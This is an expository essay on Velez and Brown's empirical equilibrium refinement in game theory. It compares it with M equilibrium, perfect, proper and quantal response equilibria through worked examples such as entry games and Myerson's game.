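Velez and Brown direct their objection at the 2021 paper, but its definition excludes (a2, b2). It starts from interior profiles and only then adds their limits. In Myerson's game, every interior profile that qualifies has a1 and b1 chosen more than half the time, so no sequence of such profiles converges to (a2, b2). Goeree and Louis, in *Online Appendices B–G for M Equilibrium*, restate the definition for interior profiles as inequalities. For choices, these amount to

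(σ_i(a) − σ_i(b)) × (U_i(a, σ) − U_i(b, σ)) ≥ 0,

together with the rule that equally likely actions must pay the same. Weak payoff monotonicity combines the same inequality with the converse rule, that actions which pay the same must be equally likely. Full payoff monotonicity requires both rules.

The two theories can therefore disagree even about interior play. In another game from the 2021 paper, both players choose from R, B and Y, and each player's own payoffs are as follows, with her action in the row and her opponent's in the column:

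| | R | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **B** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Y** | 2 | 3 | 4 |

R and B always give a player the same payoff. Suppose both players choose R, B and Y with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. R and B then pay 2.75 and Y pays 2.25, so each player chooses the worst action least often, and the profile belongs to an M equilibrium. It is not weakly payoff-monotone, because R and B pay the same but R is more than five times as likely. R and B tie whatever the opponent does, so moving to a nearby profile cannot break the tie, unlike in the game of chicken. They must therefore have equal probabilities in every weakly payoff-monotone profile and in every limit of such profiles. This means the Nash equilibrium in which both players always choose R is not an empirical equilibrium, even though no action weakly dominates R. M equilibrium includes it as a limit of profiles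 in which R becomes ever more frequent. Goeree and Louis call M equilibria "colorable" if tied actions are always equally likely, but their general definition does not require this.

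## Empirical equilibrium: which dominated equilibria survive

A profile σ* is an empirical equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium and some sequence of weakly payoff-monotone profiles converges to it. The profiles in the sequence need not be equilibria. Players in them may make frequent mistakes that greatly reduce their payoffs, as long as no player chooses an action more often than another whose payoff is at least as high.

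Velez and Brown motivate the definition with a thought experiment. A researcher records how often people choose each action in several games and concludes that their choice frequencies are always weakly payoff-monotone. She then asks which Nash equilibria of a new game she might observe, at least approximately. Suppose that no sequence of weakly payoff-monotone profiles converges to the equilibrium σ*. Then, for some r > 0, every profile within distance r of σ* violates weak payoff monotonicity. Choice frequencies that close to σ* would falsify her theory, so while she holds it she must regard σ* as implausible.

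In Myerson's two-by-two game, payoff-monotone play has player 1 choosing a1 at least half the time, so it is far from (a2, b2). If 60% of the people in her role chose a2, that would already refute the theory, even though their play would still be far from (a2, b2). The researcher would also need enough observations to tell 60% from 50%.

The argument applies to a single body of data, but Velez and Brown also interpret it dynamically. If play moves towards some Nash equilibrium, for reasons they leave unmodelled, and choice frequencies remain payoff-monotone throughout, then that equilibrium must be an empirical equilibrium. Neither interpretation guarantees that play approaches an equilibrium, because uniformly random choice is also payoff-monotone and people could keep choosing that way.

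In *Empirical bias of extreme-price auctions* (2019), Velez and Brown point out that an equilibrium that passes the test may still never matter in practice. The test only identifies the equilibria that a cautious analyst cannot dismiss by appealing to payoff monotonicity, so someone who wants a prediction needs further reasons to choose among them.

### Existence

A refinement that sometimes excluded every equilibrium of a game would be of little use. Velez and Brown show that this never happens, using the logit rule, a standard model of noisy choice. Under this rule, player i chooses action a with probability

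exp(λ × U_i(a, σ)) / Σ exp(λ × U_i(b, σ)),

where the sum runs over all her actions b. The number λ measures her precision. If λ is zero, she chooses every action equally often, and as λ grows she concentrates on the actions that pay most. Her expected payoffs depend on what the others do, and theirs depend on her. A profile in which everybody follows the rule, given everybody else's play, is a logit quantal response equilibrium, or logit QRE.

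For any λ, the rule maps each profile continuously to another, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives at least one logit QRE. Because the exponential function is strictly increasing and never zero, every action in a logit QRE has positive probability, actions with higher expected payoffs are more likely, and actions with equal expected payoffs are equally likely. Every logit QRE is therefore interior and payoff-monotone.

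Now take a logit QRE for each λ = 1, 2, 3, … The profiles lie in a closed and bounded set, so some subsequence converges to a profile σ*. Suppose that at σ* player i's payoff from action b exceeds the payoff from action a by δ > 0. Far enough along the subsequence, the difference is at least δ/2, so a's probability is at most exp(−λδ/2) times b's. This bound goes to zero as λ grows, so a has probability zero in σ*. Thus σ* uses only best responses and is a Nash equilibrium. It is empirical because payoff-monotone profiles converge to it.

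Velez and Brown first gave a shorter argument that empirical equilibria exist. It combined the claim that every proper equilibrium is empirical with Myerson's proof that proper equilibria exist. Heller's game, in which every payoff is zero, is a counterexample to that claim because every profile in it is proper but only uniform play is empirical. The existence result was still correct, and the logit argument replaced the faulty one in 2023.

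### Approximation by interior, fully monotone play

Weak payoff monotonicity, unlike the full version, lets a player choose a better and a worse action equally often. Velez and Brown prove that no equilibrium survives only because of this leniency, since a Nash equilibrium is empirical if and only if it is the limit of profiles that are both interior and fully payoff-monotone.

One half of the proof is immediate, since every payoff-monotone profile is weakly payoff-monotone. For the other half, it is enough to show that every weakly payoff-monotone profile μ has interior, payoff-monotone profiles arbitrarily close to it.

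A natural first try is to mix into each player's strategy a small amount of her logit response to μ. But when everybody does this, all the expected payoffs shift slightly. Two actions that tied under μ may no longer tie, and the added amounts, which treat them as equal, would then be wrong. Velez and Brown avoid the problem by letting each player respond to the finished mixture instead. For a small positive number ζ, they take a profile γ such that, for every player i,

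γ_i = (1 − ζ) × μ_i + ζ × (i's logit response to γ).

Because γ appears on both sides of the equation, we again need Brouwer's theorem to show that it exists. The logit part gives every action positive probability, so γ is interior. To check that γ is payoff-monotone, we compare any two of player i's actions, a and b.

If μ_i gives a and b the same probability, the first terms are equal, so any difference between γ_i(a) and γ_i(b) comes from the logit part. The logit part is larger for the action with the higher payoff under γ, and equal for both actions if their payoffs are equal.

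If μ_i gives a the higher probability, a must have a strictly higher payoff than b under μ. Both strict inequalities still hold at every profile sufficiently close to μ. Since γ approaches μ as ζ shrinks, they hold at γ when ζ is small enough. A finite game has finitely many pairs of actions, so a single value of ζ works for all of them. Replacing each profile in the original sequence with such a γ, chosen ever closer to the profile it replaces, produces an interior, payoff-monotone sequence with the same limit.

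The theorem makes the test easier to apply. To show that an equilibrium fails, one can assume that nearby play is interior and fully monotone, which removes many awkward cases. To show that it survives, one can use any weakly payoff-monotone sequence, however artificial. Velez and Brown now use full payoff monotonicity in the definition, which does not change the set of equilibria that survive.

### The dominance inequality

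Suppose that action b weakly dominates action a for player i. Then b pays at least as much as a whatever the others do, so in every weakly payoff-monotone profile she chooses a no more often than b. A weak inequality that holds all along a sequence also holds at its limit. Every empirical equilibrium σ* therefore satisfies

σ*_i(a) ≤ σ*_i(b).

A weakly dominated action can thus have probability at most 1/2, or at most 1/(m + 1) if m other actions dominate it.

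Therefore, no pure equilibrium in a weakly dominated action survives, because the player would always choose that action and never the one that dominates it. A dominated action can be part of an empirical equilibrium only if the player mixes it with other actions.

The conclusion also holds when only a mixture of actions dominates a. The mixture's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs of the actions in it, so at any profile at least one of them has a payoff at least as high as a's. The player chooses that action at least as often as a, so a is again chosen at most half the time.

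A two-by-two game from Velez and Brown shows how much dominated play can remain:

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **a2** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

For player 2, b1 strictly dominates b2, so she chooses b1 in every Nash equilibrium. Player 1 then gets 2 from either action and may mix them in any proportion. But a1 weakly dominates a2, because if player 2 chose b2, player 1 would get 2 from a1 and nothing from a2. The only perfect equilibrium is (a1, b1).

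The dominance inequality requires player 1 to choose a1 at least half the time, and every such mixture survives. Let player 2 choose b2 with a small probability ε, and let player 1 choose a1 with a fixed probability p of at least 1/2. Player 1's expected payoff is 2 from a1 and 2 − 2ε from a2, so he may choose a1 more often than a2 or equally often. Player 2 almost always chooses her better action. These profiles are weakly payoff-monotone for every small ε, and as ε goes to zero they converge to the equilibrium in which player 1 chooses a1 with probability p.

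The payoff advantage of a1 disappears along this sequence, but the frequency of a1 need not change, because the condition uses only the order of the payoffs. The condition allows p to end near 1, if player 1 reacts to the slightest difference in payoffs, or near 1/2, if player 1 hardly notices small differences. It excludes only equilibria in which player 1 plays the weakly dominated action more often than a1. Player 2's payoff is 3 − p, so she gets 2 in the perfect equilibrium and as much as 2.5 in the other survivors.

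### An entry game

Often the dominated action also has to occur with a certain frequency for the equilibrium to hold together, because it keeps another player from changing her behaviour. A version of the earlier entry game, without the blunder, is an example. The row player is the possible entrant and the column player is the incumbent:

| | Acquiesce | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
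| **In** | g, 1 | −l, 0 |

The entrant gains g > 0 if she enters and the incumbent acquiesces, and loses l > 0 if she enters and the incumbent fights. Acquiesce weakly dominates Fight, since the incumbent's payoffs from the two differ only if the entrant enters.

Let q be the probability that the incumbent fights. Entering then pays g(1 − q) − lq, so staying out is a best response when

q ≥ g / (g + l).

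If the entrant is certain to stay out, the incumbent gets 2 whatever she plans, so any q that meets this condition gives a Nash equilibrium. If the entrant enters with any positive probability, the incumbent's only best response is to acquiesce, and the entrant then strictly prefers to enter. The Nash equilibria are therefore the strict equilibrium (In, Acquiesce), which always survives, and the deterrence equilibria, in which the entrant stays out and q is at least g/(g + l).

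In a deterrence equilibrium, the probability of fighting, q, must be at least g/(g + l) to keep the entrant out, while the dominance inequality limits q to at most 1/2. Both conditions can hold with strict inequality only if g/(g + l) is below 1/2, which means that l is greater than g.

Suppose it is, and take any q above g/(g + l) and no higher than 1/2. Let the entrant enter with a small probability ε. Acquiescing then gives the incumbent a strictly higher payoff than fighting, and she acquiesces at least as often as she fights. Staying out gives the entrant a strictly higher payoff than entering, and the entrant almost always stays out. The profile is weakly payoff-monotone, and as ε goes to zero it converges to the deterrence equilibrium with that q. The equilibrium with q exactly equal to g/(g + l) also survives, because one can approach it from slightly higher values of q.

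With g = 1 and l = 3, staying out is a Nash equilibrium for every q from 1/4 to 1, but only the equilibria with q from 1/4 to 1/2 survive. Suppose entrants come in 1% of the time and incumbents plan to fight 40% of the time. The average payoff from entering is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, against 0 from staying out. The incumbent's average payoff is 1.99 from acquiescing and 1.98 from fighting. Both entrants and incumbents choose the action with the higher payoff more often, so an observer would have no reason to doubt payoff monotonicity.

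With g = 3 and l = 1, the incumbent would have to fight at least three times in four to deter entry. Every deterrence equilibrium then violates the dominance inequality, and only (In, Acquiesce) survives. If there were almost no entry and incumbents planned to fight 80% of the time, they would be choosing the worse action four times as often as the better one.

The dominance inequality is necessary for survival but not sufficient. When g = l, the deterrence equilibrium with q = 1/2 satisfies it but does not survive. The payoff from entering is then g(1 − 2q), which is at least zero because q is at most 1/2 in any weakly payoff-monotone profile. The entrant therefore enters at least as often as she stays out, so no sequence of such profiles converges to Out.

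Selten's 1965 example is this borderline case, because player 1's possible gain from passing the move equals the possible loss. The entry game in the KTH notes, without the blunder, is another borderline case. In both games, the test rejects the empty threat in every form, but if the threatened player stood to lose slightly more, some of the mixed versions would survive.

The size of the incumbent's own loss does not affect which values of q survive. They would be the same if she lost a million instead of 1 by fighting an actual entrant, because entry can always be made rare enough for the expected loss from planning to fight to become trivial. But at any given rate of entry, such as 1%, one would expect people to plan fights less often when fighting is ruinous, and a condition that uses only the order of payoffs cannot capture this.

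Velez and Brown analyse a bidding game with a similar structure. Two players, Underdog and Top Dog, each bid 10, 15 or 20 for a pie worth 40. The higher bidder gets the pie and pays her bid to the other player, and Top Dog wins ties. If Underdog wins the pie, it shrinks to 20. For Underdog, 10 weakly dominates 15, and 15 weakly dominates 20.

If Top Dog bids 15, Underdog gets 15 from a bid of either 10 or 15. Top Dog gets 25 against either bid, whereas cutting her bid to 10 would give her 30 if Underdog bids 10 but only 15 if Underdog bids 15. She therefore stays at 15 only if Underdog bids 15 with probability at least 1/3. The dominance inequality limits that probability to at most 1/2, and Velez and Brown show that exactly the mixtures between these limits survive. The pure equilibrium in which both bid 10 also survives, but the one in which both bid 20 does not. Underdog gets 15 in the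 mixed equilibria and only 10 in the undominated one, so she gains when Top Dog expects her to use a dominated bid some of the time.

### Equilibria and outcomes

The test can reject an equilibrium without ruling out its outcome. With g = 1 and l = 3, it rejects the pure equilibrium (Out, Fight) and every other deterrence equilibrium with q above 1/2. But the entrant stays out and the incumbent gets 2 in all the deterrence equilibria, including those that survive, so these exclusions don't narrow the prediction about whether entry occurs. With g = 3 and l = 1, no deterrence equilibrium survives, so the test also rules out the entrant staying out. The two-by-two game with payoffs of 2 and 3 lies between these cases, since (a2, b1) can still occur, but with probability at most 1/2.

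The analysis above treats the entry game as simultaneous, so the incumbent commits to fight or acquiesce before she knows whether anyone will enter. An experimenter can ask for such a commitment, but in a real market the incumbent usually waits, and q cannot be observed if no one enters. An incumbent who faces an actual entrant also loses a full unit by fighting, however rare entry is. The survival of deterrence in the simultaneous game is therefore weak evidence that incumbents would fight when they choose after entry.

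Like admissibility, all these exclusions depend on exact ties. If the incumbent got 2.01 instead of 2 from planning to fight an entrant who stays out, (Out, Fight) would survive. Velez and Brown note that if all of a game's payoffs were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, every Nash equilibrium would be empirical with probability one. They answer that nobody draws the games of interest at random. The rules of an auction or a voting procedure create ties systematically, for example by giving every losing bidder the same payoff. This is a good answer for the entry game too, where the tie exists because the incumbent's plan has no effect unless somebody enters.

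### Copies of an action

Another objection is harder to meet. Suppose that the incumbent has k buttons that all mean Fight, with identical consequences for both players, and one that means Acquiesce. Economically nothing has changed. But the dominance inequality now applies to each button separately: none of them can be more likely than Acquiesce. The total probability of fighting can therefore be as high as

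k / (k + 1).

By the same reasoning as before, deterrence survives if and only if g/(g + l) is below this bound, which simplifies to g < k × l. With g = 3 and l = 1, this condition fails for one, two or three copies of Fight. With four, the bound is 4/5, and the deterrence equilibria with q from 3/4 to 4/5 survive. Copies of Acquiesce lower the bound. With g = 1 and l = 3, listing Acquiesce three times limits the probability of fighting to at most 1/4, so deterrence no longer survives.

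Velez and Brown acknowledge that the refinement is sensitive to redundant actions, and they make use of this. In their example, a planner wants an agent to have a healthy lunch unless she strictly prefers an unhealthy one. The planner can ask her to report whether she prefers the healthy lunch, prefers the unhealthy one or is indifferent. Two of the three reports lead to the healthy lunch, so an indifferent agent gets it with probability 2/3. A menu with nine labels for the healthy lunch and one for the unhealthy lunch raises this probability to 9/10. An agent with a strict preference always gets the lunch she prefers.

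Some cost of this kind is hard to avoid in any refinement. Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, prove that Nash equilibrium is the only solution concept that satisfies three axioms:

- Players choose strictly dominant actions with positive probability.
- If players might use a profile in each of two games, they might also use it in any weighted average of the two.
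- Players can shift probability freely between two indistinguishable actions, and deleting one of them changes nothing.

Every refinement therefore violates at least one axiom. Empirical equilibrium violates both parts of the axiom about indistinguishable actions. Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium satisfies that axiom, since copying an action doesn't affect whether an action is a best response, but it violates the axiom about averages, because an action can be undominated in each of two games but dominated in their average. Velez and Brown had to give up some axiom, but the theorem doesn't show that they chose the right one.

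A defender of the test could reply that the list of actions is part of what the researcher observes. A nearly indifferent person who faces four buttons for Fight and one for Acquiesce may well press a Fight button most of the time. If so, a theory of choice frequencies should predict this, and a theory that ignored the copies would be wrong. This defence is reasonable in a laboratory, because the experimenter fixes the buttons, every subject sees the same ones, and the prediction can be tested.

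It is much weaker outside the laboratory. An incumbent can fight by cutting prices, advertising or going to court. With no official list of actions, the analyst has to decide whether these count as one action or three, and for some values of g and l her decision determines whether deterrence survives.

A rule that merges all actions with identical consequences would not remove the problem. Let g be 3 and l be 1, and suppose the incumbent has four ways to fight, which all give the entrant −1 but give the incumbent 0, −0.01, −0.02 and −0.03. No two are identical, so the rule merges nothing. Weak payoff monotonicity still allows the incumbent to choose Acquiesce and each kind of fighting a fifth of the time. Entering then yields 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so deterrence survives as it did with exact copies.

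A more cautious approach is to check how much a conclusion depends on the strict form of the condition. Velez and Brown define a weaker version with a parameter m between 0 and 1. If one action's payoff is at least as high as another's, its probability must be at least m times the other's. Setting m to 1 gives weak payoff monotonicity, and setting it to 0 removes every restriction. They introduced this version because framing and rounding affect real choices, and because they found requiring equal probabilities for actions with equal payoffs uncomfortably strong.

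In the entry game with a single Fight button, this version limits q to 1/(1 + m), and deterrence survives if and only if m × g is less than l. Setting m to 1/k therefore has the same effect as listing k copies of Fight. With g = 3 and l = 1, deterrence is excluded as long as m is at least 1/3, so an analyst who assumes people acquiesce at least half as often as they fight can still rule it out. The pure threat, in which the incumbent is certain to fight, is excluded under much weaker assumptions, because the probability of fighting stays below one for any positive m and any finite number of copies.

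## How the survivors differ from perfect and proper equilibria

Payoff monotonicity allows some dominated actions, and Velez and Brown give examples of empirical equilibria that admissibility, perfection and properness all reject. They also give examples of equilibria that satisfy all three but are not empirical, so their test is neither weaker nor stronger than any of the three.

In the two-by-two game with payoffs of 2 and 3, empirical equilibrium allows player 1 to play the dominated action a2 up to half the time, while admissibility, perfection and properness all require player 1 to play a1 with certainty.

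An equilibrium can also be empirical but not perfect even when it uses no dominated action. In the earlier three-player game, T and B are both undominated for player 1, but only T can be played in a perfect equilibrium, because it gives a slightly higher payoff than B when slips are rare and independent. Payoff monotonicity requires only that player 1 choose T at least as often as B, so every equilibrium in which player 1 plays B at most half the time is empirical. The equilibrium in which player 1 always plays B is undominated but not empirical.

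A variant of matching pennies shows that a perfect equilibrium need not be empirical. Player 1 hides a penny heads up or tails up. Player 2 can either grab the penny or guess which side is up and win it if the guess is right. In every Nash equilibrium player 2 grabs the penny, so player 1 loses it however she hides it. Every probability of hiding it heads up, including 1, is part of a perfect equilibrium.

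Suppose that weakly payoff-monotone profiles converge to an equilibrium in which player 1 hides the penny heads up more than half the time. Close to the limit, guessing heads gives player 2 a higher payoff than guessing tails, so player 2 guesses heads at least as often. Hiding the penny heads up is then no safer for player 1 than hiding it tails up, so she cannot do it more often, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out a bias towards tails, so the only empirical equilibrium is the one in which she hides the penny each way half the time. Properness selects the same equilibrium, but it assumes that the worse guess is far rarer than the better one, while weak payoff monotonicity requires only that it be no more common.

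### Myerson's game with a third action

Perfection, properness and payoff monotonicity select different sets of equilibria in a family of games that Velez and Brown build by adding a third, dominated action for each player to Myerson's two-by-two game. The family has two positive parameters, c1 and c2. The table gives player 1's payoffs. Player 2's are the same with the roles exchanged and c2 in place of c1.

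| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 1 | 0 | −7 − c1 |
| **a2** | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| **a3** | −7 − c1 | −7 | −7 |

Action a2 weakly dominates a3, and the two tie only against b3. Player 1 is therefore willing to use a3 only if player 2 is certain to choose b3, and the same is true with the players swapped. So either both players choose their third action for certain or neither uses it. If neither uses it, the original two-by-two game remains. The Nash equilibria are (a1, b1), (a2, b2) and (a3, b3).

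The equilibrium (a1, b1) passes every test because it is strict, while (a3, b3) fails them all because both players choose a dominated action with probability 1.

To classify (a2, b2), let q1 and q3 be the probabilities of b1 and b3. The expected payoff of a1 exceeds that of a2 by

q1 − c1 × q3.

Choosing a1 instead of a2 gains 1 if player 2 chooses b1 and loses c1 if player 2 chooses b3. The 7 cancels because it is subtracted from the payoffs of both actions against b3. For player 2, the advantage of b1 over b2 is p1 − c2 × p3, where p1 and p3 are the probabilities of a1 and a3.

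Perfection allows any pattern of mistakes. If each player's third action is much more likely than the first, and both are rare, then a2 and b2 are the best responses. This works however small c1 and c2 are, so (a2, b2) is always perfect.

The equilibrium (a2, b2) is never proper. Near it, player 2 gets about 0 from b1 and about −7 from b3, so in an ε-proper profile q3 is at most ε × q1. The advantage of a1 over a2 is then at least q1 × (1 − c1 × ε), which is positive once ε is below 1/c1. Player 1 therefore chooses a2 with probability at most ε, so play cannot be close to (a2, b2).

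Under weak payoff monotonicity the answer depends on the parameters. Suppose that weakly payoff-monotone profiles converge to (a2, b2). Near the limit, b1 pays player 2 more than b3, so q3 is no greater than q1. Player 1 chooses a2 far more often than a1, so a2 must pay strictly more, which requires q1 to be less than c1 × q3. Together,

q3 ≤ q1 < c1 × q3.

These inequalities can hold only if c1 is greater than 1. The same argument for player 2 gives p3 ≤ p1 < c2 × p3, so c2 must be greater than 1 too. A large c1 cannot compensate for a small c2, because player 2 would then have no reason to prefer b2.

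If c1 and c2 both exceed 1, let each player choose the first and third actions with a small probability δ each, and the second action otherwise. Then player 1's payoff from a2 is (c1 − 1) × δ higher than from a1 and about 7 higher than from a3, and b2 is similarly better for player 2 than b1 and b3. These profiles are weakly payoff-monotone and converge to (a2, b2) as δ goes to zero. So (a2, b2) is an empirical equilibrium exactly when c1 and c2 are both greater than 1.

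Reprints of Myerson's original game usually have −9 where Velez and Brown have −7 − c1 and −7 − c2, which makes both parameters 2. The equilibrium Myerson used to argue for properness, (a2, b2), therefore passes Velez and Brown's test. Suppose each player chooses the first action 3% of the time, the second 95% and the third 2%. The actions' expected payoffs are then −0.15, −0.14 and −7.06. The probabilities and the expected payoffs rank the actions in the same order, and play is close to (a2, b2).

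Myerson's objection to perfection also applies here. In the two-by-two game, (a2, b2) is not empirical, but adding a dominated action for each player makes it empirical. Payoff monotonicity prevents this only when the possible loss from the added action is no larger than the gain from reaching (a1, b1).

### How much rarer the worse mistake must be

According to *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025), players under properness make their mistakes "in a somewhat rational way". The refinements differ in how rational these mistakes must be.

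Suppose a theory requires each player's first action to be at least K times as likely as the third whenever the first has the higher payoff. Near (a2, b2), q1 must then be at least K × q3 but less than c1 × q3. The equilibrium survives if and only if c1 and c2 both exceed K. Perfection imposes no such requirement, so K is 0. Weak payoff monotonicity sets K to 1, and the weaker version of payoff monotonicity from the previous section, with parameter m, sets K to m. Properness imposes the requirement for every K, however large, so no finite c1 and c2 are large enough for the equilibrium to survive.

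Velez and Brown explain the contrast with properness by the two roles of its single parameter, ε. As ε goes to zero, play approaches the equilibrium and players become infinitely sensitive to payoff differences. Separating these roles changes the result. Suppose c1 and c2 are 20, and each player chooses the third action with probability δ, the first with probability 15δ, and the second otherwise. The second action is then best, because 15 is less than 20. The third action is also less than a tenth as likely as the first, so for small δ the profile satisfies the ε-proper inequalities with ε fixed at 1/10, and it still does as δ goes to zero and play converges to (a2, b2). This equilibrium is not proper only because properness also requires ε to fall below 1/20.

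According to Velez and Brown, properness concerns how a maximising player should interpret another player's possible mistakes, while empirical equilibrium is a test for an outside observer who sees how often players choose each action.

According to *S Equilibrium* (2023), nearly all refinements require the equilibrium strategy to be a best reply to each of a sequence of interior beliefs that converge to the equilibrium. Some survivors do not meet this requirement. In the three-by-three game, a2 meets it along the sequences above, so the only difference there is in how often players may make mistakes. In the game with payoffs of 2 and 3, the dominated action a2 is never a best reply to interior play. Player 1 continues to choose it often because the payoff difference is small and the condition places no lower limit on her sensitivity to it.

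One can therefore relax properness without admitting dominated actions. *S Equilibrium* mentions one such concept, the "profect" equilibrium of Goeree and Louis, in which mistakes that lose more payoff are less likely, but not infinitely less likely. Under this ranking and the usual best-reply requirement, (a2, b2) survives in Myerson's three-by-three game, but the dominated mixtures in the game with payoffs of 2 and 3 do not.

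### When every payoff is the same

Some proper equilibria are not empirical, even though properness demands much more than payoff monotonicity when payoffs differ. Velez and Brown (2019) stated in *Empirical strategy-proofness* that every proper equilibrium of a finite game is empirical. They corrected this in *The Foundations of Empirical Equilibrium* with a counterexample, Heller's game, in which every payoff is zero.

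In that game no action has a lower payoff than another, so the ε-proper inequalities impose no restriction. Every interior profile is ε-proper for every ε, and every other profile is a limit of interior ones, so all profiles are proper equilibria. Only uniform play is an empirical equilibrium.

A proper equilibrium is empirical if it is the limit of ε-proper profiles in which each player gives equal probability to actions with equal payoffs. Suppose a player in an ε-proper profile, with ε below 1, chooses a more often than b. Then a's payoff must be at least as high as b's, since otherwise a's probability would be at most ε times b's. Weak payoff monotonicity requires a's payoff to be strictly higher, so an ε-proper profile can violate it only by giving different probabilities to actions with equal payoffs.

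Ties in the equilibrium itself don't rule it out if nearby play breaks them in a suitable direction. Ties that persist however the others play cause the difficulty, and they occur in less artificial games too. If a player has two weakly dominant actions, each does at least as well as the other against everything, so their payoffs are always equal. In a proper equilibrium she can play either one exclusively, but in an empirical equilibrium she must play both with equal probability. In Hillas and Kohlberg's game, the tie between M and B also indirectly fixes how player 2 divides her choices between L and R.

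Heller's game depends on the strict rule for ties, which the version with parameter m relaxes. If a player has two actions that tie and m is 1/2, each action may have any probability from 1/3 to 2/3. For any positive m, however, this version still excludes the profiles in which every player chooses one action with certainty. These profiles are proper, so the two concepts remain distinct even under a much looser rule for ties.

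### The refinements side by side

The table lists the Nash equilibria that each refinement keeps. Where only one player's behaviour is in question, it gives only that behaviour.

| Game | Undominated | Perfect | Proper | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myerson's two-by-two game | (a1, b1) | (a1, b1) | (a1, b1) | (a1, b1) |
| Game with payoffs of 2 and 3 | a1 for certain | a1 for certain | a1 for certain | a1 at least half the time |
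| Entry game, l > g | (In, Acquiesce) | (In, Acquiesce) | (In, Acquiesce) | (In, Acquiesce), and Out with Fight between g/(g + l) and 1/2 |
| Three-player game | any mixture of T and B | T for certain | T for certain | T at least half the time |
| Hiding a penny | any mixture | any mixture | heads up half the time | heads up half the time |
| Three-by-three, c1 or c2 at most 1 | (a1, b1), (a2, b2) | (a1, b1), (a2, b2) | (a1, b1) | (a1, b1) |
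| Three-by-three, c1 and c2 above 1 | (a1, b1), (a2, b2) | (a1, b1), (a2, b2) | (a1, b1) | (a1, b1), (a2, b2) |
| Hillas and Kohlberg's game | any mixture of L and R | any mixture of L and R | any mixture of L and R | L half the time |
| All payoffs zero | every profile | every profile | every profile | uniform play |

### Should the size of c matter?

In the three-by-three game, only the empirical equilibrium prediction depends on c1 and c2. Velez and Brown consider this a merit and ask the reader to think of the payoffs as dollars.

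Suppose first that c1 and c2 are one cent. Near (a2, b2), choosing a1 instead of a2 loses player 1 an extra cent if player 2 chooses b3 and gains a dollar if player 2 chooses b1. Since b3 costs player 2 about $7 and b1 costs almost nothing, player 2 should not choose b3 more often than b1. Then a1 is better than a2, and people who respond to payoffs at all would not keep choosing a2. Admissibility and perfection do not rule out a2 because it does better than a1 against b3, if only by a cent.

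Now suppose that c1 and c2 are $100,000. Player 1 does better with a2 unless b1 is at least 100,000 times as likely as b3. A cautious person might well stay with a2, but (a2, b2) is still not a proper equilibrium, because properness requires b3 to become rarer relative to b1 without limit.

This is a good argument for letting c matter, but a weak one for a cut-off at 1. Velez and Brown concede that nobody should expect laboratory behaviour to change abruptly there. The range of behaviour that would support (a2, b2) is more informative than whether it passes the test. Suppose people choose the first action 300 times in 10,000. With c1 and c2 equal to 2, they must choose the third action more than 150 and at most 300 times to support (a2, b2). Yet the first action costs them at most three cents compared with the second, and the third costs about $7. It would be strange to find mistakes of such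 different sizes almost equally common. With c1 and c2 equal to 100,000, the third action needs a frequency of only a little more than three in ten million. The test keeps (a2, b2) in both cases, but the equilibrium is a realistic concern only in the second.

The test also does not depend on a payoff that ought to matter. If we replace every 7 in the table with a million and leave c1 and c2 at 2, a player near (a2, b2) loses about a million dollars by choosing the third action, so we would expect it to be much less likely than the first. Payoff monotonicity still allows the two to be equally likely, and the threshold stays at 1. Properness rejects (a2, b2) here, for what seems to be the right reason.

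All four refinements keep (a1, b1) however large c1 and c2 become, because it is a strict equilibrium. Many people would still regard it as the riskier of the two equilibria. For example, if c1 is 100,000 and player 2 chooses b1 almost always but b3 once in 50,000 times, a1 pays player 1 about a dollar less than a2 on average.

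## Models of noisy choice that select the same equilibria

Theories of noisy choice try to explain the choice frequencies that payoff monotonicity only describes. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces these theories to experiments in which people compared the intensity of two lights or two sounds. Their answers followed the intensities but were somewhat random when the difference was small. In the economic version, players compare expected payoffs instead. They tend to choose the better action but make more mistakes when the difference in expected payoff is small.

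### Quantal response equilibrium

A quantal response function p_i converts the expected payoffs of player i's actions into probabilities of choosing them. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, is a profile σ in which, for every player i,

σ_i = p_i(U_i(a, σ), U_i(b, σ), …).

The profile appears on both sides because each player responds to payoffs that reflect the others' noise. A QRE is therefore a fixed point of noisy responses, as a Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of best responses.

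In an example from Goeree and colleagues, two players each choose between two locations. If the other player goes to location 1 with probability p, location 1 pays V − p, because of congestion, and location 2 pays 0.5. Suppose that each player chooses a location with probability proportional to its payoff, a rule due to the psychologist Duncan Luce. In a symmetric QRE, p must then satisfy

p = (V − p) / (V − p + 0.5).

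With V = 5/3, the solution is p = 2/3. Location 1 then has a payoff of 1, twice that of location 2, and each player chooses it twice as often. A best responder would always choose location 1, since its payoff is at least 2/3 whatever the other player does.

Luce's rule does not work when payoffs are negative, and adding a constant to every payoff changes its predictions. The logit rule avoids both problems by taking exponentials of the payoffs first.

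If any response function were allowed, QRE would be an empty theory, because a function could ignore payoffs and simply return whatever frequencies the researcher observed. In 2005, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey therefore proposed four conditions. A response function that meets them is regular, and so is any QRE based on such functions:

- Interiority: every action has positive probability.
- Continuity: small changes in payoffs cause only small changes in probabilities.
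- Responsiveness: if one action's payoff rises and the others stay the same, the player chooses that action more often.
- Monotonicity: an action that pays strictly more than another is strictly more likely.

The listed conditions don't cover ties, but continuity and monotonicity imply that actions with equal payoffs are equally likely. Suppose that a and b have the same payoff. If we raise a's payoff by any amount, however small, a becomes more likely than b. By continuity, a must be at least as likely as b at the tie. Raising b's payoff instead gives the opposite inequality, so the two are equally likely. Every regular QRE is therefore interior and payoff-monotone.

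### What regular QRE predicts in a single game

Conversely, Velez and Brown show that every interior payoff-monotone profile of a given game is a QRE for some regular response functions. A researcher who studies one game and may choose any regular response functions can therefore fit exactly the interior payoff-monotone profiles. A good fit in that game is evidence for nothing more specific than payoff monotonicity.

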